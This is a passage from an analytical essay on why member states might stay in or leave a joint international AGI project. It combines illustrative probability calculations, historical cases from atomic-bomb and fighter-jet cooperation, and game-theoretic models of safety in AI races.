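A state's chance of finishing first alone could depend heavily on whether its progress is its own or relies on answers from the leader's models, and today's benchmark scores would look the same in both cases. Suppose a state is five months behind, and the error in forecasting who finishes first is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months. If its progress is its own and the gap stays the same, it has a 34% chance of finishing first. If it relies on the leader's models and the leader stops selling access, the gap might grow to 15 months, and its chance would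 fall to 11%.

A member of a joint project could also overestimate its own AI capability. Its national laboratory might use the project's models every day to write code, generate training data and check results. The laboratory's own models would look impressive, and a minister could easily take that as proof that the country no longer needed its partners. The country would find out only after leaving how much of its progress had come from the project.

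### From months to chances

The following illustration converts these estimates of the gap into a trailing and a leading state's chances of winning a solo race to AGI, again with a standard deviation of 12 months. The trailing state may prefer the 93 days (about three months) reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading state may prefer CAISI's eight months, although that figure is for another model tested half a year earlier. Each state also has internal models three months ahead of its public ones. In two rows of the table, each state counts its own hidden lead but overlooks the other's.

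| Public gap each state assumes | Hidden models | Trailing state's view of its own chance | Leading state's view of its own chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assume 5 months | Both ignore them | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Trailing 3, leading 8 | Both ignore them | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Both assume 5 months | Each counts only its own | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Trailing 3, leading 8 | Each counts only its own | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |

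If the two sides would lose a combined 0.2 from a break-up, they can still reach a deal if the total is at most 1.20. Choosing the more flattering estimate and forgetting the other side's hidden models together prevent a deal, though neither does so alone. If the combined loss were only 0.1, either would be enough to prevent one. If AGI is far off and the forecasting error has a standard deviation of 24 months, the total in the last row falls to 1.18, because a lead of a few months today then has less effect on who wins.

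A careful government would not make the mistake in the last two rows, since it knows that rivals have internal models too. If each side added three months for the other's hidden work, both errors would disappear, but each would still have to guess the right number of months. Suppose both agree that the public gap is five months. The leading state's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, and it assumes the same is true of the trailing state. If the trailing state's internal models are really nine months ahead of its public ones, it is actually one month ahead overall and correctly puts its chance at 0.53, while the leading state still puts its own at 0.66. The two estimates add up to 1.19, although neither state has reasoned badly.

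### What joining would reveal

Members of a joint project would know much more about one another than the United States and China do. They would see the project's training runs, losses and failed experiments, and their researchers would work together. A state that left would know almost exactly how good its partners' best shared model was when it left. Its partners would know much less about any programme it had been running at home. This is closer to Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which only one side has private information, than to a case where both sides do. But the leaver's knowledge would become outdated. OpenAI's record suggests that a state that left in January 2026 and expected its former partners to continue at their old pace could have been badly wrong by the autumn.

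Forethought's approval rule for training runs above 10^27 FLOP would reveal or prevent the largest national runs, but a member with better methods might not need a run that large. If a 50-fold reduction in compute like the one Magic reports held at that scale, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would produce as good a model as an ordinary run at the threshold, and it would not need approval. The project could lower the threshold if it learned of the method, which gives the member another reason to keep it secret.

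A member could also improve an open model with reinforcement learning, or train a national model on answers from the project's models. The project could record how each member used its models and check whether any had collected unusually many answers. But a government that used the models for ordinary work across all its ministries would also collect millions of answers, so the project might not be able to tell from the records whether that government planned to train a model on them.

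Chips would be harder to hide, at least for the smaller members. By the Oxford memo's figures, a secret cluster of 50,000 top-end chips would be less than 5% of the American stock in October 2025, but almost two-thirds of the other G7 countries' combined stock. The United States could set aside that many without anyone noticing a shortage, but Canada or Japan would have to buy them from suppliers in partner countries, which would notice the order. A smaller founder's secret is therefore more likely to be a training method, which a small team could develop on computers the project already allows that country to have.

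## Past misjudgments of rivals' technology

By 1941 a few British scientists had worked out how an atomic bomb could be made, which the far richer United States had not. The United States then offered to share the work. Britain let the offer pass, partly because it misjudged how fast the American programme would grow. Its position was much like that of a small founding state in a joint AGI project that has a secret training method.

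### Britain and the atomic bomb

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed that it would take tons, which nobody could have produced. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. The Americans were behind at this point. A British physicist who visited in 1940 had found their work slower than Britain's, and another discovered in August 1941 that the head of the American uranium committee had locked the British papers in his safe.

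On 11 October 1941 President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill, suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, when he said he was willing to collaborate, but the two programmes stayed separate. Britain had refused to join a shared project rather than left one, but both decisions depend on how well a state expects to do by itself.

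The American nuclear programme overtook the British one within a year. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States planned to spend $85 million on it, and its progress astounded the British scientists who visited in 1942. On 30 July, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little or nothing to bring to a merger. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Britain by then lacked the steel and skilled men to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium.

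Britain was right in 1941 about who was ahead but wrong about how long its lead would last. The MAUD Committee saw part of the problem, because it thought the full-scale plants would have to be built in the United States. A country today with an excellent training method and a twentieth of the world's compute could make the same mistake. But the comparison is loose, because a good enough method can make up for a shortage of chips, whereas no British discovery removed the need for enormous factories.

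### Why Britain held back

Brown writes that the British responded coolly because they felt they were ahead in the science and because imperial attitudes blinded them to what they could afford. Robert Norris, a biographer of Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, likewise writes that the British "naively believed their project to be superior".

Another reason was that they doubted the Americans could keep the work secret. They also feared that the United States would withdraw into isolation after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned him in 1941 that whoever owned a uranium separation plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". Cherwell did not want Britain to be at another country's mercy, however much he trusted that country.

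The worry about secrecy was mistaken, or at least one-sided, because a Soviet agent in London had already given Moscow the MAUD report. Cherwell concluded that Britain should not press the Americans to undertake the work, which makes sense only if they would not do it without being pressed. If they were going to build the plant anyway, staying out would leave Britain just as exposed as he feared, with no say in how the Americans used it. Even the wish for independence therefore depended partly on underestimating the American programme.

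The timing of Anderson's change of mind also suggests that belief in a British lead mattered. In July 1942 Britain still wanted its own bomb after the war, but Anderson now favoured a merger because, he said, the Americans were pulling ahead. America's entry into the war had also made isolation less of a worry, so belief in the lead was probably not the only thing that had held Britain back, but the response of 1941 is hard to explain without it.

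### From American restrictions to the Quebec Agreement

By the time Britain wanted a merger, the Americans no longer did. In October 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Roosevelt's chief science advisers, persuaded him to develop the bomb independently. Conant set out the case in a letter to Bush that December, which Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. Conant argued that allies should share military secrets only to help win the current war, and that telling Britain how to produce fissile material (the explosive part of a bomb) would not help because Britain was not producing any. Restricting the information would also make it easier to keep secret.

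The Americans stopped sharing what they knew about heavy water, plutonium and bomb design. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists, which slowed the American work that relied on them.

Conant was right about secrecy, since Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, became the most important of the wartime atomic spies. But he was wrong to think that Britain had nothing to add. Wellerstein credits the British team with major contributions to the bomb, and by March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided they wanted help from James Chadwick and a few others. In 1941 Britain had thought it was ahead and did not need the United States, and in 1942 the United States made nearly the same mistake about Britain.

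Meanwhile, the Tube Alloys directorate estimated what Britain would need to build a bomb without American help. A plant to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day would cost up to £3 million to develop and up to £50 million to build. The plutonium route needed a reactor in Canada that would take up to five years to build. The whole project would need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and it would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. Everyone consulted agreed that Britain should first try again to get American cooperation.

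This exercise is one of the more useful precedents for a member considering exit. By estimating the cost of their own plan, British officials could see that they could not carry it out alone in wartime, even without learning any American secrets. States sometimes misjudge their chances of succeeding alone because they misjudge what they can do at home. A careful budget can correct that kind of error, but the British could not have used one to work out how soon the Americans would finish.

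Churchill eventually won Roosevelt over, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. The two countries agreed to pool their work, not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent, and to have a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members oversee the project. In return, Britain let the president decide how far it could exploit atomic energy commercially after the war. Britain could have asked to join in 1941 as the country with the better science, but by 1943 it was plainly the junior partner. Norris describes how Groves kept the British away from much of the engineering by using a clause that allowed "ad hoc arrangements" for large plants.

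The closest any partner came to leaving the joint atomic project was after the bomb was finished. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to share atomic secrets even with Britain and in effect turned the project into an American one. Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when it passed the act. *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2022) cites a later conversation in which Senator McMahon told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it had it known. McMahon may only have been polite, because spy scandals had already turned many members of Congress against sharing. But if he meant it, the two leaders who made the agreement helped to wreck their own project by hiding its terms from Congress, which had to uphold them.

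Britain secretly began its own atomic bomb programme in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and Britain tested one in October 1952. This took nearly six years, even with what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos. Britain wanted a bomb of its own, so testing one seven years after the United States was soon enough, but a delay that long could mean failure for a state trying to reach AGI before everyone else.

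### How long the American monopoly would last

American leaders in turn underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, met to advise on atomic policy. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Groves argued that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to press ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets "more manageable". Bush and Conant favoured a free exchange of information under an international organisation.

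The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. According to *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, an article on the agency's website, analysts had warned in an earlier estimate that such judgements were "at best educated guesswork", but in July 1948 they still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. The test came nearly four years before the most probable date and, more seriously, ten months before the earliest date they had considered possible.

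Several mistakes led forecasters to predict the Soviet bomb too late. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post about Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, reports that Groves doubted the skill of Soviet engineers and that other commentators did not realise how much uranium the Soviets had. American industrialists encouraged the doubts. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that one of them argued that even with the full blueprints for the American separation plant, the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". He had seen how hard it was to build the plant in Tennessee and assumed that it would be even harder in Russia.

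Soviet secrecy also made accurate estimates difficult, and the National Security Archive adds that CIA analysts were too preoccupied with broad Soviet intentions to pay much attention to the nuclear question. Fuchs's information also saved the Soviets time, which no estimate of their factories would have revealed. An AI developer that trains on a rival model's answers, or steals that model's weights, could surprise analysts in the same way.

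Groves's estimate of twenty years was less absurd than it looks now. By Kimball's account, Stalin's own scientists had told him that a bomb would take ten to twenty years. If people inside the Soviet programme could be that wrong, contempt for Russian engineering cannot explain the whole American error. Both sides underestimated how much faster a country can build a bomb once it knows that one works and makes it a national priority.

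### Did the forecast shape the Baruch Plan?

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator, presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international agency would control dangerous activities such as uranium mining and enrichment, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the agency was working. The Soviets wanted to ban the weapons first and keep their veto, and the talks failed.

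Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* calls forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb a crucial driver of policy in these years. They may have mattered because the longer a country expects its lead to last, the more it will ask for in exchange for giving it up. If international control had taken effect in mid-1948, an American who expected the monopoly to last twenty years from 1945 would have thought the plan gave up seventeen years of it, while someone who knew when it would actually end would have counted about one.

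American officials' views on an international agreement to control the atomic bomb roughly matched how long they expected the US monopoly to last. Groves expected a long monopoly and saw a lasting advantage in it, while Bush and Conant expected a much shorter one and wanted an agreement. But their policy preferences may have shaped their forecasts, since an official who wanted to keep the monopoly had a motive to believe that no other country would soon have a bomb.

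Other evidence suggests that the forecast mattered less than this. Baruch based his plan on one by State Department advisers, who had also let the United States keep its bombs until the later stages, even though they knew its monopoly would be temporary. The CIA's estimates of 1948 and 1949 came too late to influence the terms. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb programme and had his own reasons to refuse inspection. Overconfidence probably made the American terms harsher, but with a correct forecast the United States might well have offered a gentler plan that the Soviets also rejected.

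A member with a large lead in a joint AGI project could make a similar mistake without leaving. It might expect its partners to need a decade to catch up, and so insist on keeping the strongest models in its own data centres until every other safeguard was in place. If they need only two years, it will have damaged cooperation within the project to protect a short-lived advantage.

### What the German scientists believed

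From July 1945 Britain held ten German scientists, most of whom had worked on uranium, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When one of them asked Werner Heisenberg, the group's leading theorist, whether the house might have hidden microphones, he laughed at the idea. Their remarks are therefore better evidence of what they believed than anything they told an interrogator.

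The German nuclear scientists interned at Farm Hall, England, in 1945 had generally assumed that they led the world in uranium research. When they heard on 6 August that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first did not believe it had anything to do with uranium. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann, told the others that they were all second-raters if the Americans had a uranium bomb.

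The Germans had in fact been years behind. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, and the Germans had still not managed one when the war ended. German officials had decided in 1942 against attempting a bomb on an industrial scale. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have dared to ask for 120,000 men to build one in the spring of that year.

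The error lasted because the Germans knew little about the American work and judged it by their own. American physicists had stopped publishing on fission in 1940, and the Germans seem to have taken the silence for a lack of progress. They did not expect anyone else to make a bomb during the war when their own best physicists could not see how. An AI laboratory that has failed at something for two years could likewise assume that its rivals cannot do it either, and it would not learn otherwise from researchers who publish nothing.

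The news did not convince all the physicists that they had simply been outdone. Within hours, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because, deep down, they had not wanted to succeed, but Hahn did not believe him.

Only translated excerpts of the conversations survive, chosen by the officers who were listening. They are also limited evidence about cooperation, because nobody had offered Germany a joint project. Still, the error may have led the scientists to expect better treatment, since they thought the victors would value their knowledge. An unofficial estimate like this can last for years when nobody has to test it in a negotiation.

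### When the rival was weaker than it seemed

The Germans thought they were ahead, and the Allies feared they were right. Germany had excellent physicists, and Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls worried that the Germans might already be working on a bomb, and recommended that Britain start producing its own so that it could threaten to retaliate. Houghton titled the opening chapter of a dissertation on American atomic intelligence "A Reasonable Fear". Since a German bomb might have lost the Allies the war, preparing for one made sense even if they thought it unlikely.

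Fear of a German bomb encouraged cooperation by making speed more important than keeping the work national. In November 1944 the American Alsos mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the joint project carried on. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because there was no German bomb to race against, and hardly anyone followed him. By then the bomb was close, the war with Japan was still going on, and the governments had other uses for the weapon. Partners who come together because they fear a rival may therefore stay together for other reasons.

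The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a larger and more public error. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many such missiles it would deploy.

| Date of the American estimate | Period it covered | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
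| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | Autumn 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Actual deployment | 1961 | About 4 launchers |

The forecast of 500 missiles described what Soviet industry could build if the government gave missiles priority. Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better missile because the first was huge and slow to fuel. Nikita Khrushchev had good reason to hide this and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. The estimates fell only after satellites had photographed much more.

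Some of the analysts estimating Soviet missile strength had a stake in the result. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles of its own, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers. The Army and the Navy thought it had only a few. John F. Kennedy had made the supposed Soviet lead in missiles an issue in the 1960 election, and his administration went on to expand the American missile force even though the United States turned out to be ahead.

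The same alarm helped to repair Anglo-American nuclear cooperation. Brown describes how Sputnik made American defence officials feel vulnerable in 1957, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing that the two countries pool their efforts again. In 1958 they signed a defence agreement that restored the exchange of nuclear technology. This was only partly the result of error, since Sputnik was real, but an exaggerated view of an outsider's strength can evidently make a partner look more useful. If members of a joint AGI project overestimated China, for example, they might stay together longer than accurate estimates would justify, although they might also cut corners on safety to keep up.

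### An exit that worked

No state in these cases left because it correctly believed it could succeed alone. France comes close. In 1983 Britain, West Germany, Italy, Spain and France began planning a joint fighter aircraft. *Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie 2025), an official Royal Air Force history, describes two years of increasingly bad-tempered negotiations.

France wanted a lighter aircraft that could attack ground targets and perhaps land on its aircraft carriers, while the others wanted a heavier one better at air combat. In June 1985 Britain wanted engines with 91.7 kilonewtons of thrust each, Germany and Italy wanted 90, and France wanted 84. France also wanted a design office in Paris and a French technical director. Keith Hayward, in The Aviation Historian, adds that France wanted to protect exports of its Mirage 2000 and build up its own engine maker, Snecma.

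The other four believed that France was playing for time. The British ambassador in Paris warned that every month of delay let Dassault, the French manufacturer, sell more Mirages and get further with its own new fighter. A member of an AGI project could likewise delay joint decisions while its national programme advanced.

Britain offered to settle the technical dispute with flight simulations. In July 1985 all five air forces sent representatives to a British Aerospace site at Warton. The Germans and Italians used the simulator and agreed with the British about the engines, but the French did not use it and asked for six months to a year of further study. Ritchie regards this as obstruction, but France had some reason to distrust a test held at the factory of Dassault's main competitor.

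By late July the two sides were only 2 to 4 kilonewtons apart on thrust. They still disagreed about weight, wing area and how to divide the work, and on 2 August Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement in Turin without France. Spain joined them in September. The five countries had never started full development together, so France left the preparations for a joint project rather than the project itself.

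Some of the numbers the partners had fought over were wrong. One of their main disputes had been whether to set the aircraft's empty weight at 9.5 or 9.75 tonnes, and the Turin agreement set it at 9.75. In January 1986 the manufacturers reported that an aircraft meeting all the requirements would weigh more than 10.5 tonnes. The agreed figure was too low by about three times the difference that had helped to divide the partners.

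France went on to build the Rafale, which continuing export success may keep in production into the 2040s (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *Rafale*). France had judged its ability correctly and on good evidence. Dassault had already sold some 1,500 Mirages abroad and was working on a Rafale demonstrator, which flew in 1986. The partners do not seem to have doubted that France could build a fighter, so neither hidden strength nor overconfidence explains the split well. The countries wanted different aircraft, and each wanted its own industry in charge.

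The cost of leaving was also modest. Michael Heseltine, the British defence secretary, argued that a national fighter would cost 15% to 20% more than a joint one. Ritchie thinks that collaboration also brought significant costs and delays, but cannot say how much of the saving they offset. Going alone still caused France some difficulty, and it tried and failed to recruit Spain as a partner in 1987 and 1988.

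The main difference from AGI is that France did not have to finish first. The Rafale and the rival Eurofighter Typhoon both entered service and found buyers. If the first AGI gave its owner a lead that nobody could close, a state that left the joint project and finished second would have made the wrong choice, however good its AGI was. Rushing to build AGI could also make other states less safe, whereas haste on the Rafale did not make Europe's other air forces less safe.

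### The same split in 2026

France and Germany began another joint fighter in 2017, and Spain later joined. The fighter was the centrepiece of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a €100 billion programme that also included drones and a secure data network called a combat cloud. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed in June 2026 to drop the fighter. Dassault had argued for years with Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, about control and specifications. France again needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier, and this one also had to carry nuclear weapons. Merz said Germany needed neither ability.

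After FCAS collapsed, France decided to build its own next-generation combat aircraft. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, reports that France aims to have it flying conventional missions by 2040. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, says he could develop it for well below €50 billion. His company would receive much of the money, so he is not a neutral judge. The €100 billion for FCAS is a poor comparison because it covered more than the fighter. France's success with the Rafale supports his claim, but nobody will know for many years whether he is right.

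France is also keeping much of the joint research. Its defence minister told parliament in June that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested over eight years would help it continue, as Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040* reports. A government that has just lost a joint project has a reason to say this, but by the time a partnership fails, its members may indeed be better able to work alone than when they joined.

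Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) cites a report that Germany told France it wanted to withdraw. Yet Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in November that German industry could not build such an aircraft alone. According to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026), Germany expects to decide by the end of March 2027 between joining the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme and backing an Airbus-led project with other European partners. It has also bought American F-35s.

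Germany thought it had little chance of succeeding alone, but this did not keep it in the joint project, because it could turn to other partners and buy an aircraft in the meantime. A member of a joint AGI project might likewise leave for a rival partnership, or settle for buying access to another country's models. Even if its partners knew that it could not build AGI alone, they would be wrong to conclude that it had to stay.

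### Which errors people remember

These cases are famous because something went wrong or turned out surprisingly well, so they cannot show how often governments misjudge rivals. The Soviet bomb was a shock because it arrived years before the CIA expected it. If the CIA had been right, few people would now read its estimate. When a rival takes longer than expected, there is often no memorable event, so the error is usually forgotten unless it becomes an election issue, as the missile gap did.

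The same records also contain accurate judgements. Anderson was right in 1942 that Britain's asset was dwindling. In July 1983, two years before Turin, the head of British defence sales predicted that France would demand leadership of the airframe and an engine based on Snecma's design, and he recommended going ahead with only Germany and Italy.

Forecasts of the Soviet bomb also varied widely. According to Marginal Revolution, an engineer writing in *Look* magazine in 1948 predicted 1954, many scientists said 1952, some thought 1970, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it in the mid to late 1950s. Only the Air Force got it right. The guesses were spread over two decades, so one was likely to be close whatever the date, and a single success is weak evidence of skill. In 1961 the Air Force thought the Soviets had about thirty times as many missile launchers as they did. It may have tended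 to expect the worst, which would explain both its accurate forecast of the bomb and its large overestimate of the missile launchers.

Successful exits attract attention for a similar reason. The Rafale is still flying, while national projects that governments abandoned are easy to overlook. Britain considered building a fighter called the P.110 before it turned to collaboration, and few people outside aviation have heard of it. To learn how often confident governments are right, a historian would have to collect every written estimate of a country's prospects alone, including those that led nowhere, before looking up what happened. Studies that score officials' forecasts work this way, but nobody has compiled such a record for decisions to leave joint technology projects.

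## When learning the truth keeps members in and when it drives them out

Suppose a member holds a 0.30 share of a joint project, puts its solo chance at 0.50 and would lose 0.1 by leaving. It needs a share of at least 0.40 to stay, so it is about to leave. If it then learns that its solo chance is 0.25, it needs a share of only 0.15 and stays.

Another member holds a share of 0.20, puts its solo chance at 0.25 and would also lose 0.1 by leaving. It needs a share of at least 0.15 to stay, so it stays. If it then learns that its solo chance is really 0.50, it needs at least 0.40 and leaves, unless the members can change the shares.

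The first member had overrated itself and the second had underrated itself before each learned the truth. The officials in Friedman's survey made both kinds of error.

### Why fixed shares make disclosure riskier

A member with a fixed share stays as long as it thinks its chance of succeeding alone is no higher than its share plus what it would lose by leaving. With a share of 0.30 and a loss of 0.10, that limit is 0.40. A member that plans to stay already puts its chance at or below the limit, so learning the true chance either changes nothing or makes it leave. Learning the truth can keep a member in only if it would otherwise have left.

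Learning the truth can change whether a member stays, even if its judgement is perfectly sound. Suppose a member knows that its solo chance is equally likely to be 0.20 or 0.50. Its estimate is 0.35, which is below its limit of 0.40 for leaving, so it stays. If a test then reveals the true figure, the member leaves half the time. With a share of only 0.20, its limit would be 0.30, so it would leave without the test and stay half the time with it. A project with fixed shares therefore has most to gain from disclosure when a member is about to leave, and most to lose when all members are content. But waiting until a member is about to leave is also risky, because a member that has announced its exit may find it hard to back down.

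If the shares can change, the second member need not leave. Suppose the others would also lose 0.1 from a break-up. Once they too learn that the member's solo chance is 0.50, they will be willing to give it a share of up to 0.60, and it needs only 0.40 to stay. But if only the member learns this, the others may keep offering what a weak member would accept.

Flexible shares give weak members a reason to avoid being tested. When the first member's solo chance turns out to be 0.25, the others need to give it a share of only 0.15 to keep it in. If the two sides split the gains from staying together evenly, the first member's share falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Keeping some equity in reserve could help, because a strong member's share could then rise without anyone else's falling. Forethought's plan, which otherwise fixes the founders' equity, leaves 23% for later sale. A small founder with just under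 2% and a solo chance of 0.25 would need about 13 points more, so the 23% could cover one such discovery but not two.

### Racing against a known rival

Disclosure can also change how dangerous a race would be if the project broke up. Several models examine this effect, but they cover states or firms that are already racing or deciding whether to stop. None includes a joint project that a member could leave. The models are relevant to membership mainly because the danger of a race is a large part of the downside of leaving.

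*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety. A disaster harms everyone equally. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, and at full enmity the team minds that victory as much as a disaster. In its abstract, *Racing to the Precipice* calls it surprising that the teams create more danger when they know more about each other.

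The reason is easiest to see with two states at full enmity. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for a more general model that includes this one as a limiting case. When each state knows only its own capability, and capabilities are spread evenly upwards from zero, a state puts half of its capability into safety, up to the maximum of 1. When both capabilities are public, the weaker state puts nothing into safety, and the leader can put no more into safety than the amount by which its capability exceeds the weaker state's.

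| Capabilities of the two states | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 50% | 20% |
| Average, if capabilities range from 0 to 2 | 33% | 42% |

Public information makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one much safer. In this example, the harm outweighs the benefit on average. If the states did not know even their own capabilities, the risk would be zero, because neither could tell whether cutting corners would decide the race or only make its own victory more dangerous.

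### How decisiveness changes the result

In this model, even the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and let luck play a part. They introduce a number, *m*, for decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one state's performance is better by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)).

At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows without limit the better performer always wins. The table shows how much a performance lead of 0.1 helps at three levels of decisiveness. It also shows the risk of disaster between two states that know they are equally capable, with enmity at 0.9.

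| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

When luck matters a lot, even two equal states have little to gain by skimping on safety, so both develop the technology safely. As luck matters less, a small gain in speed is worth more, and each state gives up more safety to get it.

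When information about capabilities is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind sees that cutting corners will not help it catch up, but states that discover they are close compete harder. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This threshold would be different with other settings.

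Secrecy leads to bad outcomes at low decisiveness, when luck plays a large part in who wins, because of how weak states behave. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know how strong its rival is takes more risks, hoping its rival is weak too, and sometimes it wins. It would take fewer risks if it could see that its rival was far ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases. In their account of the missile gap, secrecy led the United States to race harder because it thought it was behind. Sputnik showed publicly that the two superpowers were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of a nuclear race, while South Africa built six bombs in secret without provoking one. These cases fit the model only loosely. The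 United States was actually ahead in missiles, and South Africa, used as an example of a small gap with a capable leader, was still far behind the superpowers with six bombs.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but after a project breaks up, both the state that left and its former partners would be running risky systems. In an extension that allows for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states spend less on safety, because each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. In the example with capabilities from 0 to 2 and full enmity, states that knew nothing about anyone's capability faced no risk of disaster under the basic model. If the loser's safety mattered as much as the winner's, their risk would be 50%.

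### What decisiveness means for membership

Decisiveness also determines how much a member's chance of winning alone changes when it learns who is ahead. Suppose two blocs share a project equally and each would lose 0.1 from a break-up. Each stays if its chance of winning alone is at most 60%. Suppose both then learn that one of them would have a performance lead of 0.1. If decisiveness is 2, that bloc's chance is 55% and it stays. If decisiveness is 6 or 20, it leaves unless the blocs can change their shares. At 20, the leader would need a 78% share to stay and the other bloc only 2%, so a new division could still satisfy both.

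Making a race safer can lead members to leave the project, because they lose less by leaving. Suppose a member has a share of 0.30 and a solo chance of 0.45. If the danger of a race brings its loss from leaving to 0.2, it needs a share of 0.25 (0.45 − 0.2) and stays. If public information makes the race safer and cuts that loss to 0.1, it needs 0.35 and leaves. Conversely, two equal members who know they would race recklessly have a strong reason to stay together, provided that their governments take the danger seriously.

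Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. They use the atomic bomb to illustrate the change. In 1939 and 1940, physicists disagreed enormously about how much uranium a bomb would need, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty was small enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. If AI follows the same course, members could compare their capabilities fairly safely early in a project, but doing so shortly before AGI might tempt the leader to leave.

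States might also disagree about which stage they had reached. A government convinced that a larger cluster will produce AGI next year would consider the race decisive, while one that expects to need another breakthrough would not. In the model, both states know the true value of *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that without this knowledge, a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive.

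### Finding out whether a rival has stopped

A government that knows exactly how strong a rival is may still not know whether the rival has kept a promise to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a dangerous technology at the same speed until they stop, and each can stop only once. They suggest that the model may also apply to countries. As long as either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay.

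Each firm also fears that its rival may never be willing to stop. Suppose a firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is only 8%. It discounts future profits at 10% a year, and a year of racing carries a 63% risk of disaster. The table gives the value of four strategies in years of current profit, using the profit figures from Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Average delay | Stop at an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
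|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

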